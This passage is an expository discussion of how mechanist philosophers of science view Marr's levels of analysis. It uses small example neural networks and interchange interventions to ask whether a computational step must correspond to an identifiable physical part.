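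Other philosophers of science, known as mechanists, explain a system by identifying its parts, what they do, and how their organization produces the behavior. They object to treating Marr's levels as independent. In their view, a more abstract description covers the same mechanism with fewer details. They might explain the six-weight network by saying that each neuron computes how far one input exceeds the other, and the output adds the two results. This explanation combines the function, the steps and the parts. A matrix-by-matrix description covers the same mechanism but keeps nearly every detail, even those that don't matter.

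Mechanists do not count a step as established until someone identifies the part that carries it out. Interchange interventions are one way to do that. Bechtel, himself a mechanist, and Shagrir defend Marr's levels because even a perfect account of the parts does not explain why the function suits its surroundings. Zednik, drawing on cognitive science, warns that the boundaries between steps often cut across the boundaries between physical structures. In the three-neuron network, the amount by which b exceeds a is spread over all the neurons, so a mechanist would have to accept that combination as a part of the mechanism or conclude that the network has no step that computes it.
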